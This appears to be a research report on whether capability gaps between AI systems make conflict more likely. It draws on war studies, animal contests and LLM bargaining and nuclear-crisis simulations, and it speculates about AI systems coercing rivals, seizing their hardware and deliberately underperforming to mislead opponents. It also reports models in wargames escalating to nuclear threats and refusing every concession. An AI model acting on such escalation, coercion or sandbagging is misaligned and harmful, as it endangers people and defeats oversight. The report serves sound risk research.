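In the results of Hegre (2008), *Gravitating toward War*, unequal pairs of states seem less prone to conflict, but power itself raises the risk. An increase in one state's power therefore makes conflict more likely, even if it also makes the pair more unequal. Comparing equal and unequal pairs doesn't show this effect. Hegre uses the idea of a gravity model, in which two bodies affect each other more if they are large and close together. Powerful states have more interests abroad and more means to pursue them. He argues that size and distance predict conflict better than anything else in studies of pairs of states, and that most of these studies fail to take size properly into account.

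In a hypothetical example, one of two equally strong states becomes four times as strong. Its greater reach doubles the risk of conflict, but the new inequality cuts that risk by a quarter, so overall the risk rises by half. If the other state had instead shrunk to a quarter of its strength, the gap would also be 4 to 1, but the risk would fall by more than 60%, because the shrunken state's smaller reach would halve the risk and the inequality would cut the remainder by a quarter.

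Gaps between AI systems will mostly open because the leader improves. If Hegre's result carries over, that improvement could raise the risk of conflict, even though unequal pairs fight less than equal pairs of the same total strength. The analogy is strongest for a system that gains access to more machines and markets as it improves, and so meets more rivals. It does not fit a system that becomes better at mathematics but stays on the same servers, because that system's reach has not grown.

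How fast relative power changes may also matter. In his master's thesis, *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, Fogg (2009) assembled more than 571,000 observations of pairs of states between 1821 and 2001. He found that war was more likely when relative power was shifting faster, and that the dissatisfied challenger did not usually provoke it. Both results fit the idea of preventive attack, though they could also reflect upheavals such as revolutions, which change a state's power quickly.

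### Other explanations for the pattern

Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, doubts that equal power causes disputes. States tend to appear in regional clusters, as they did when the Spanish empire in the Americas broke up. Neighbours that become independent together develop under similar conditions and end up similarly strong, and their relative strength then changes little. Their disputes may therefore result from how they began rather than from their equal power. When Gibler controlled for any one of several measures of the conditions under which states entered the international system, he found no statistical relation between equal power and the start of disputes from 1816 to 2001. He also found no relation between equal power and war.

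Gibler credits a colleague, Marc Hutchison, with observing that most wars have been between unequal states and coalitions. But most pairs of states are unequal, so this does not show that inequality is dangerous. For example, if 90% of pairs were unequal and accounted for 80% of wars, an equal pair would be more than twice as likely to fight as an unequal one.

Gibler's objection has a close parallel in AI. Two systems that rival companies release in the same month may be about equally capable, and they may also not have settled how to divide customers, hardware or authority. If they clash more than other pairs, the lack of a settlement could be the cause, and making one system more capable would not fix that.

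*Power, Parity, and Place* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports that there is still no consensus on whether equality or a large imbalance of power triggers more disputes. It argues that studies misjudge relative power when they ignore the loss-of-strength gradient, which the economist Kenneth Boulding proposed in 1962. A state is strongest at home, and its usable power declines as its forces move away. Suppose one state is four times as strong as another, but loses half of its usable power for every 2,000 kilometres its army travels. If it fights 4,000 kilometres away, on the weaker state's territory, the two are equally strong. A study that ignored distance would count that war as a fight between very unequal opponents.

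For AI systems, limited access may have the same effect as distance. A system that can easily defeat a rival on a shared network may have little power over machines that are disconnected from that network, or that the rival's owners can switch off by hand. Two systems could therefore be unequal in one dispute and nearly equal in another, and a single capability score for each would not show the difference.

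The studies give weak support to the view that conflict is less likely when one side is much stronger. The effect is much smaller than that of being neighbours, and it can disappear once a plausible alternative explanation is taken into account. Unlike the laboratory experiments, the studies include enormous gaps, and they give little sign that very unequal pairs are especially likely to fight. But this evidence may not apply to AI systems. A weak state can usually turn to other states, while a weak AI system might have no allies. A conqueror also has to govern a hostile population, whereas a stronger AI system could take over a weaker one's hardware without having to govern anybody.

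### When strength and possessions don't match

If the danger comes from a mismatch between power and possessions, as in Powell's model, studies that measure only the capability gap would give confusing results. Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari (2019), in *A Theory of Power Wars*, looked for such a mismatch in 273 pairs of bordering states between 1960 and 2006. They measured military power by the number of soldiers and used economic output to represent political power, which in their theory determines how much each side gets in peacetime. If one state had 70% of a pair's soldiers and 40% of its output, the mismatch would be 0.3.

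The mismatch is largest when one state has all the soldiers and the other has all the output. Without controls, the odds of a new conflict were 4.5 times as high at that extreme as with no mismatch. With three sets of controls, which included factors such as past rivalries, population and mountainous terrain, the odds were 2.7 to 5.8 times as high, though the lowest estimate was only marginally significant. For a mismatch of 0.3, a new calculation from the results without controls gives a yearly chance of a new conflict of about 7%, compared with just under 5% for no mismatch.

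Herrera and colleagues present these results as correlations and leave causation to later work. A state that expects a war recruits soldiers, so the danger of war may cause the mismatch. Economic output is also a rough measure of what a state has at stake in a dispute. The controls do not include the balance of military power, so the results can't show whether the mismatch predicts conflict better than the gap does, which would be the most useful comparison for the question about AI.

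Their example of a dangerous mismatch is Yemen, where the Houthi movement had long had little share in political power. It grew much stronger when parts of the armed forces loyal to the former president, Ali Abdullah Saleh, sided with it, and in 2014 it went to war. The Houthis also had old grievances, which an AI whose abilities have outgrown its resources may not have.

### Why strong states' demands fail

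The studies discussed so far count conflicts regardless of how they began. The forum user asked about threats that one side carries out, and the closest historical record of these is the collection of 210 demands in Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011). It includes a case only if one state explicitly demanded a material change from another, such as leaving a piece of territory, and threatened force if it refused.

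States typically make coercive demands of much weaker opponents, yet the demands often fail. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser, 2010) argues that targets resist because giving in once may make them look like easy victims and invite further demands. Suppose a target would lose 0.4 by fighting and 0.3 by meeting a demand. If no other demand would follow, it should give in. If it expects a 50% chance of a second demand of the same size, which it would also have to meet, it would lose 0.45 on average by giving in, so it should fight.

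The challenger could still avoid war by demanding only 0.25, in which case the target would lose 0.375 on average, or by offering something in return. But it has to know how much the target fears a second demand. Sechser argues that military strength makes challengers more likely to underestimate this fear and to offer too little compensation. This is a reason to expect more refusals than in the earlier invented examples, where the target of a much stronger system defied only 5% or 10% of that system's threats.

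His main illustration is the 1939 crisis between the Soviet Union and Finland, which Sechser describes in more detail in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*. Stalin wanted to protect Leningrad from a German attack, so he demanded a naval base at Hanko, a new border in Karelia and several islands. At one point his negotiators pointed to a map and repeatedly asked whether Finland might give up a particular island, hoping to learn how much it would concede. The Finns recognized the tactic and refused to cooperate. Stalin expected an easy victory and changed his demands little. The Soviet Union attacked on 30 November. The war lasted more than three months and killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, and Finland ended up ceding more territory than Stalin had first demanded.

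The same chapter uses a version of the ultimatum game to argue that greater power leads a challenger to make riskier demands, so its threats fail more often. It also predicts that threats succeed more often against targets that seem determined to resist, because the challenger then asks for less. In Fearon's version of the game, power had no such effect.

A much more capable AI might estimate a target's fears better than Stalin did. But those fears could still be justified, because nothing stops a stronger system from making further demands. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, point out that successful coercion needs both a credible threat to punish refusal and a credible assurance of restraint if the target complies. A wider capability gap makes the threat more credible but may make the assurance less credible.

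Some demands fail because compliance would be as bad as defeat. *Coercion, Survival, and War* studies thirty crises between the United States and weak states since the Second World War, and argues that some American demands threatened the target's survival. The United States sometimes made such demands knowingly, the book suggests, because going to war is less damaging politically and diplomatically after an ultimatum has been rejected. Austria did something similar in July 1914, when its leaders hoped that Serbia would reject their ultimatum. In such cases, the stronger side has already chosen to fight, and the threat only helps to justify the war. An AI would have reason to make such a demand if it had to answer to people or to other AI systems for starting a fight.

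### Concessions that leave no record

A list of explicit threats omits every case in which the weaker side gave in before anyone had to threaten it. Such early concessions are probably more common when the gap is wide, since a state that would obviously lose has little reason to wait for an ultimatum. This can reverse the apparent effect of the gap, as in these invented figures for 100 disputes of each kind:

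| | Near parity | Wide gap |
|---|---|---|
| Target concedes before any explicit threat | 40 | 80 |
| Explicit threats | 60 | 20 |
| Explicit threats that the target refuses | 24 | 12 |
| Failure rate among explicit threats | 40% | 60% |

A wide gap halves the number of refusals per 100 disputes, even though it raises the share of explicit threats that are refused. Strong states' threats can therefore fail often even if a wide gap makes executed threats rarer.

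Selection can also work in the other direction. If strong states threatened only targets that were sure to yield, nearly all recorded threats would succeed. But threats often fail, which suggests that strong states either misjudge their targets or don't mind a refusal.

Sechser's rules leave out other cases that matter for the comparison with AI. He excludes demands that a state only hints at, because the target may not understand them, though he thinks few demands for specific actions are implicit. He also excludes cases in which the challenger has already seized what it wants. In 1996, for example, Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on a disputed islet and telling each other to drop their claims. A state strong enough to take something without asking may never appear in the data as having made a threat. A log of explicit threats between AI systems would miss such seizures. It would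 also miss quiet concessions, such as a change in how two programs share a network.

### How animals judge an opponent

Biologists can weigh two animals, time their fight, and repeat the experiment with other pairs. Much of this work builds on the sequential assessment model, which Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar published in *Evolution of Fighting Behaviour* (1983). In the model, opponents fight in repeated bouts, such as pushes or bites, and each bout gives them a rough estimate of which one is stronger. The errors in these estimates average out as the fight goes on, and an animal gives up when it is sure enough that it is the weaker one.

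A simplified version shows how the gap affects the fight. Suppose both animals see the same evidence, and one gives up when the total evidence against it reaches five times the typical error of a single bout. New calculations give the average length of the fight and the chance that the weaker animal wins by luck:

| Difference in strength, relative to the error in one bout | Average number of bouts | Weaker animal wins |
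|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | equal chances |
| 0.1 | 23 | 27% |
| 0.3 | 15 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 5 | under 0.01% |

Well-matched opponents fight longer because they need more evidence to tell which is stronger. Enquist, Leimar and colleagues tested this prediction in 1990 with males of a small South American fish, *Nannacara anomala*. Fights between fish of similar weight lasted longer and were more likely to escalate from displays and tail beats to the more dangerous biting and mouth wrestling.

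Wars may follow a similar pattern. According to Herrera and colleagues, a 1996 study by Bennett and Stam identified equal military power as a key factor in how long wars between states last. Herrera and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't involve learning. In one version of their model, the winner of a war decides how to divide resources afterwards, and the loser may fight again if its share is too small for its strength. In this version, a first war leads to a second 33% of the time if each side has at least a third of the military power, but 12% of the time if one side has 90% of it. These findings concern how long a conflict lasts once it has begun, so they suggest that a wide gap reduces the damage per fight, but not that it prevents fights.

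The model also depends on a signal that is hard to fake. A fish can't push harder than its muscles allow, so its pushes give its opponent reliable information about its strength. An AI system can deliberately perform below its ability, and its performance in one skirmish may reveal little about how it would perform in a different kind of attack. Animals' rules for when to give up have also evolved over many generations to suit the opponents they usually meet, whereas an AI may face an opponent unlike any in its training.

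### Animals that track only their own stamina

In *The Mismeasure of Animal Contests* (2003), Phillip Taylor and Robert Elwood challenged the usual evidence that animals assess their opponents' strength. They showed that well-matched pairs would still fight longest even if each animal ignored its opponent's strength and fought until it reached the limit of its own endurance. The weaker animal would reach its limit first, so its stamina alone would decide how long the fight lasted.

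Fights between unequal animals can be shorter even if no animal assesses its opponent. Suppose stamina is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each fight lasts as long as the loser's stamina. If two opponents differ by 0.9, the loser's stamina is at most 0.1, and the average fight lasts 0.05. If they differ by 0.5, the average is 0.25, and if they differ by 0.1, it is 0.45. Across random pairs, the correlation between the stamina gap and the length of the fight is −0.5.

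Researchers can tell the two explanations apart by checking separately how the loser's strength and the winner's strength affect the length of a fight. If losers assess their opponents, a stronger winner should end the fight sooner against the same loser. If losers track only their own stamina, the winner's strength should make no difference, and two evenly matched large animals should fight longer than two evenly matched small ones. In a 2019 meta-analysis of animal contests, Pinto, Palaoro and Peixoto found stronger support for self-assessment than for mutual assessment.

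For AI systems, the two rules have different consequences when the stronger side improves. A weaker system that assesses its rival gives up sooner as the rival pulls ahead. One that fights until it runs out of hardware or money fights for just as long against an opponent ten times as capable as against one twice as capable, unless the stronger opponent destroys its resources faster. In that case the capability gap would shorten the conflict, but the weaker system would still lose most of what it had.

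### Killing when the odds are overwhelming

Fights in which either animal can retreat are a poor guide to attacks that aim to kill. The clearest figures on such attacks come from chimpanzees. *Lethal Aggression in Pan Is Better Explained by Adaptive Strategies Than Human Impacts* (2014), by Michael Wilson and co-authors, combines five decades of observations from 18 chimpanzee communities. It counts 152 killings, 58 of them observed and the rest inferred or suspected. About two thirds were attacks by one community on a member of another. The attackers usually far outnumbered the victim, by a median of eight to one.

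Eight chimpanzees can hold down and kill one with little danger to themselves, whereas a fight between two equal groups could injure many on both sides. This fits the view that an overwhelming advantage makes attack more likely because the attackers risk little. Killing the victim also removes a future rival and can open up territory, so the attackers may gain even if the victim has nothing worth taking at the time.

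The ratio of eight to one describes only encounters that ended in a killing. To estimate the risk of a killing, researchers would also need to know how often large groups met a lone stranger and left it alone, or how often the stranger escaped. The attackers' advantage was in numbers, since each was probably about as strong and as clever as its victim. For AI systems, the closest parallel is therefore an advantage in hardware and copies, which a system could have without being much more capable than its rival.

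## Experiments with language models

Researchers can make language models bargain or fight with each other thousands of times, and can vary the models separately from their situations. They can create a capability gap by pairing a stronger model with a weaker one, or a gap in position alone by giving two copies of one model different information or alternatives. An ideal experiment would vary both gaps and let either side start a destructive fight, but none of the studies described here does that. The bargaining studies include some unequal models but no fighting, while the crisis simulations include fighting but don't vary the capability gap systematically.

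### A stronger model bargaining with a weaker one

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between large language models (LLMs) from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each one, a buyer and a seller bargained over how many units to trade and at what price. Only the buyer was told whether it could expect to resell about 40 units or about 80. They took turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both earned nothing if they failed to agree.

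In the main experiment, each of nine models bargained with a copy of itself. Efficiency is the share of the maximum joint profit that the two sides obtained, counting failed negotiations as zero.

| Tier of both models | Reached a deal | Efficiency | Average rounds | Deals that lost one side money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100% | 98.9% | 3.25 | 0% |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 96.4% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
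| Baseline | 96.8% | 91.0% | 2.75 | 19.2% |

These figures come from pairs of equally capable models at three levels of ability, so they show the effect of capability rather than of a capability gap. The flagship models' advantage also disappears once delay reduces the value of an agreement. At the experiment's discount rates, pairs in all three tiers kept 65% to 68% of the possible value, because the flagship models took longer to agree.

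Every model had instructions to refuse deals that would lose it money, but the baseline models often accepted them, usually because the buyer overestimated its revenue. A weak system that misjudges its position may therefore give away too much. In the bargaining models, a similar mistake instead made the weak side too confident and led to a fight.

In a separate experiment, Liang and Xu did pair models of different tiers. OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.2 and its mid-tier GPT-5-mini played each other 480 times, half of them with each model as the seller. Every negotiation ended in a deal, and efficiency was 96.8%, statistically no different from the 96.1% of the equal pairs. The gap did affect who gained:

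| Seller | Buyer | Buyer's share of the profit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 41.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 52.3% |

The stronger model took a larger share whether it was the buyer or the seller. As the seller, it did so partly by holding out 0.43 rounds longer. If each round of delay reduces a deal's value by 10%, the extra delay reduces it by about 4%.

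With no failures in 480 negotiations, the true failure rate is probably below about 0.6%. The gap between the flagship and mid-tier models therefore didn't cause frequent breakdowns, but it could hardly have prevented any, since both kinds of model nearly always agree with copies of themselves. Pairing a flagship model with a baseline model would have been a better test. Also, neither side could gain by walking away, whereas a strong AI in a real dispute might expect to gain by fighting.

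An older experiment, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), covered a wider range of ability. It pitted six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model against each other, with the largest 64 times the size of the smallest. The larger models got better deals as buyers and as sellers. But bargaining harder can also mean losing deals. As a seller, GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit rate of the models tested but completed few sales, while weaker bargainers such as GPT-3.5 completed more at low margins.

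Two models can also differ in bargaining style without differing much in ability. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) found that most models, though not GPT-4o-mini, reached deals more often with models from their own series than with models from another. So when an unequal pair from two companies fails to reach a deal, the capability gap may not be the cause. But different styles don't always prevent agreement. In Liang and Xu's experiments, flagship models from different companies reached a deal in all 1,440 negotiations, even though Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the profit when it was the seller.

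### Equal models in unequal positions

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had copies of the same model negotiate the price of a house. The seller would accept $225,000 or more, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. Across six versions of the negotiation, the prompts varied how good each side's alternative to a deal was and how much time pressure it faced.

The four models, all small ones from OpenAI, mostly did not respond to these differences in leverage. When the prompts described the house and the local market, GPT-4o-mini settled at a median price of $225,000 in all six versions. OpenAI's o4-mini got a higher median price as a weak seller ($235,000) than as a strong one ($226,300), the opposite of what its leverage would suggest. Shah and colleagues found that models often conceded more when they were in a strong position than when they were in a weak one.

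They also conclude that bargaining ability doesn't improve with better models, but four small models from one company are limited evidence for that. Liang and Xu's results suggest that newer models do respond to leverage. They told both sides in the prompts how much each would lose by waiting, and the side that lost less was in the stronger position. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers got 40% of the profit if they were much less patient than the seller and 71% if they were much more patient, compared with about 13% and 91% in theory. The models used their advantage but stayed closer to an even split than theory predicts, much as human players did in Vollstädt's experiment.

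When leverage is very uneven but the settlement is still close to even, the mismatch between the two is the kind that is dangerous in Powell's model. The stronger side in these negotiations could only accept less than its position was worth or risk getting nothing. If it could also attack, a near-even settlement might give it a reason to fight.

The same experiment is one of the few to measure directly how often equally capable models in unequal positions fail to agree. When both sides were equally patient, 98.0% of negotiations ended in a deal. When one side was less patient, between 98.9% and 99.4% did. Deals were therefore slightly more common when patience was unequal, but the differences are only marginally significant. Both sides in the equal condition were also very patient, so neither had much reason to hurry. Testing two impatient sides would show whether equality or patience caused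 the extra failures.

Better information is another kind of advantage. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, warranty and delivery date. In some trials, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other's priorities. Each condition had 100 trials. A score of 0 means a side did no better than if it had walked away, and a score of 1 means it got its ideal deal.

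| Who knew the other side's priorities | No deal | Buyer's score | Seller's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13% | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Buyer only | 12% | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Seller only | 22% | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Both | 14% | 0.73 | 0.42 |

Knowing the buyer's priorities made the seller worse off. In its written reasoning, the model usually identified what the other side wanted, but it then tended to offer those things without getting much in return. The opening price predicted the final price better than either side's preferences did. When Cosentino and colleagues required both informed sides to plan an explicit trade before every offer, the share of negotiations without a deal rose from 13% to 20%.

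Negotiations failed most often when only the seller had the information, but this may be chance. By a new calculation, a difference as large as that between 13% and 22% would appear about 9% of the time if the information had no effect. In a second set of trials where neither side had the information, only 5% ended without a deal, so the baseline isn't stable.

These results weaken the earlier argument that a more capable system could avoid fights by learning what its target would lose by fighting. Cosentino and colleagues show that a model may have the relevant information and still not use it to bargain well. A more capable system might be better at both prediction and bargaining, but better prediction alone wouldn't be enough to avoid fights.

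### Attack or wait

In most bargaining experiments, the worst outcome is no deal. Chupilkin's *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) lets models attack each other. In each round, two copies of a model choose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. Each side does best if it attacks while the other does nothing. Peace is second best, mutual attack is third, and being attacked while doing nothing is worst.

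Chupilkin ran 320 games with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, 80 in each of four versions. When the models didn't know how many rounds there would be, 65% of games ended in an attack, nearly always in the first round. The share fell to 42.5% when the two sides could send each other messages, and rose to 81.3% when a third side joined. When the models knew the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in an attack.

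Messages reduced conflict in Chupilkin's game but not in Fearon's ultimatum game, where a side can gain by bluffing. Both sides in Chupilkin's game prefer lasting peace to mutual attack, and even non-binding messages can help them coordinate on peace.

The two sides were always equal, so the experiment can't show whether a capability gap would reduce the 65% rate. It does show how readily models attack when striking first is an advantage. Some were much more aggressive than others, and pairing models that differ in this way could by itself raise the number of fights. Suppose one model attacks in the first round 80% of the time and another 10% of the time, regardless of the opponent. Two copies of the aggressive model would fight in 96% of first rounds and two copies of the peaceful one in 19%, an average of 57.5%. A mixed pair would fight in 82%, because one attacker is enough to start a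 fight. Researchers who compared mixed pairs with pairs of identical models could mistake this effect for the effect of a capability gap.

### Simulated nuclear crises

According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), research on escalation by language models began with Rivera and colleagues' 2024 wargames, in which all five models tested were prone to sudden escalation. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne set newer models against each other in longer crises. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

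On each turn, both sides announced a planned action and then simultaneously chose an actual one, which could be different. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Small random accidents sometimes made an action more escalatory than the one the model chose.

In 95% of games, at least one model reached or passed the level of tactical nuclear use, and 76% of games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. These threats rank above tactical use, so a game could count towards the 95% even if no weapon was fired. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and accidents pushed GPT-5.2 into it twice from slightly lower levels.

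Threats usually failed. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, and de-escalating meant only choosing a less violent action. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. If AI systems behaved like Payne's models, they would refuse threats far more often than in the earlier invented examples, and a strong system could keep executed threats rare only by making few threats or carrying few of them out.

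Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they treated any concession as ruinous for their reputation. The rules of the game may also have discouraged de-escalation, because the side that chose the more escalatory action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. A model that tried to calm a crisis would therefore tend to lose unless its opponent did the same.

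### Unequal forces and unequal models in the crises

Each of Payne's two states was stronger in one kind of force. One had 1,944 nuclear warheads, and the other had 347 but a larger army. These starting forces were the same in every game, so the simulation can't show whether a wider gap makes escalation more or less likely.

Payne nevertheless argues that greater power is useless if opponents don't expect its owner to use it. GPT-5.2 held a nuclear advantage in games without a deadline, but it lost all four of those it played against other models. Its opponents learned that it would show restraint and took territory from it. In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive and won six out of eight. Payne's argument fits Schelling's view of deterrence, but the evidence comes from comparing the same model with and without a deadline, not from comparing weaker and stronger sides.

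Claude's forecasts were the most accurate of the three models' in games without a deadline, but they failed in one crisis with a 12-turn limit because they relied on GPT-5.2's past behaviour, which had changed. On turn 11, Claude was close to total victory and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint for weak resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

The tournament contains one fairly clear pairing of unequal models. Liang and Xu class GPT-5.2 as a flagship model and Gemini 3 Flash as mid-tier. The two won three games each against each other, and all three of the tournament's all-out nuclear wars happened in those six games. Deadlines, rather than the capability gap, could explain why these wars happened only in this pairing. Five of the six games had a deadline, compared with three of the six for each of the other pairs, and deadlines made GPT-5.2 escalate much further.

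Equal pairs did not behave alike either. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert. Two copies of Claude crossed the nuclear threshold on turn 4, and their game ended on turn 7. With so few games, each in a particular scenario, the models' habits and the situation matter far more than any visible effect of the capability gap.

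Some scenarios cast one side as a rising power and the other as a declining one. In all of these games, models reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted, as theories of preventive war predict. But at least one side was told in its prompt that its opportunity might not come again, so part of this reasoning may have repeated the prompt, and it isn't clear that the models would have reasoned this way without it.

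### One decision or a whole crisis

A later study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), at first sight suggests much more restraint. It asked eight models to recommend a single action in each of 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. The models didn't play against each other. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

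The difference from Payne's results is partly due to measuring nuclear use per decision rather than per game. Games in Payne's tournament lasted about 16 turns on average, or about 31 decisions between the two sides. If each decision carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, 45% of games that long would include it. Decisions in a crisis aren't independent, since one side's escalation provokes the other's, but a low rate per decision can still mean a high rate per conflict.

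The models' answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. For three models, nuclear recommendations became more common when the prompt said that the state's survival was at risk and mentioned a nuclear strike as an option. Jensen and colleagues also cite Touchent, who found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. An apparent effect of unequal strength could therefore come from the prompt's wording, since labels such as "hegemon" and "challenger" change more than the two sides' chances of winning.

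### Agents that trade with real goods

A few AI agents already bargain outside simulations. Liang and Xu describe Anthropic's Project Deal, in which agents running on the company's Claude models traded employees' real belongings and negotiated each deal without human involvement. More capable agents sold for higher prices and bought for lower ones, which supports the finding that a capability gap affects who gains. But all the agents came from one developer, and nobody in this market could gain by attacking.

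Liang and Xu also mention that Walmart has used negotiating agents from Pactum for small contracts with thousands of suppliers. As suppliers adopt their own agents, records of the negotiations could show whether unequal agents fail to agree more often than evenly matched ones. The records would be weaker evidence about violent conflict, because contracts and courts limit what either side can do.

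None of these studies was designed to find a clash between deployed agents from different developers, and none documents one. An agent that breaks into a company's computers has attacked the company, but it is in conflict with another AI system only if that system opposes it in pursuit of its own goal. This distinction may become harder to draw as companies use AI agents to defend their networks, because a defending agent may only be following its owner's instructions.

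### What the simulations leave out

A language model that loses a simulated war loses nothing outside the game. Its goals in the game come from the prompt, and its written reasons may reflect the assigned role more than any lasting goal. Payne's prompts, for example, described one leader as cautious and the other as unpredictable and willing to take high risks. Gemini's statements about using its unpredictable reputation as a tool partly echo that description. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently with the same descriptions, so the roles can't explain everything. That supports the comparison between models, but it doesn't show how any of them would act if its own hardware were at stake.

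Training may also affect the results in ways that won't hold for later models. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from training on human ratings, which rewards answers that people consider helpful and harmless. He can't confirm this from outside OpenAI. If he is right, the restraint reflects the developer's choices as well as the model's ability, and a later, more capable model could be either less or more restrained.

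The capability gaps tested so far are also small compared with the ones this report asks about. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini can both follow the rules of a negotiation, understand an offer and nearly always reach a deal. Neither can inspect the other's code, build a successor bound by a treaty, or disable the other before it responds. Developers have since released more capable models, but pairing two newer models would still leave the gap narrow.

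A more direct test would pair strong and weak models, in both roles, in a game with a costly fight, such as the ultimatum game. It would also pair equally capable models at each level, to separate the effect of the gap from the effect of ability, and vary each side's chance of winning independently of which model was playing. If equal pairs fought in 65% of games, as in Chupilkin's baseline, about 170 games per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50%. Payne's tournament had six games for each pair of different models.
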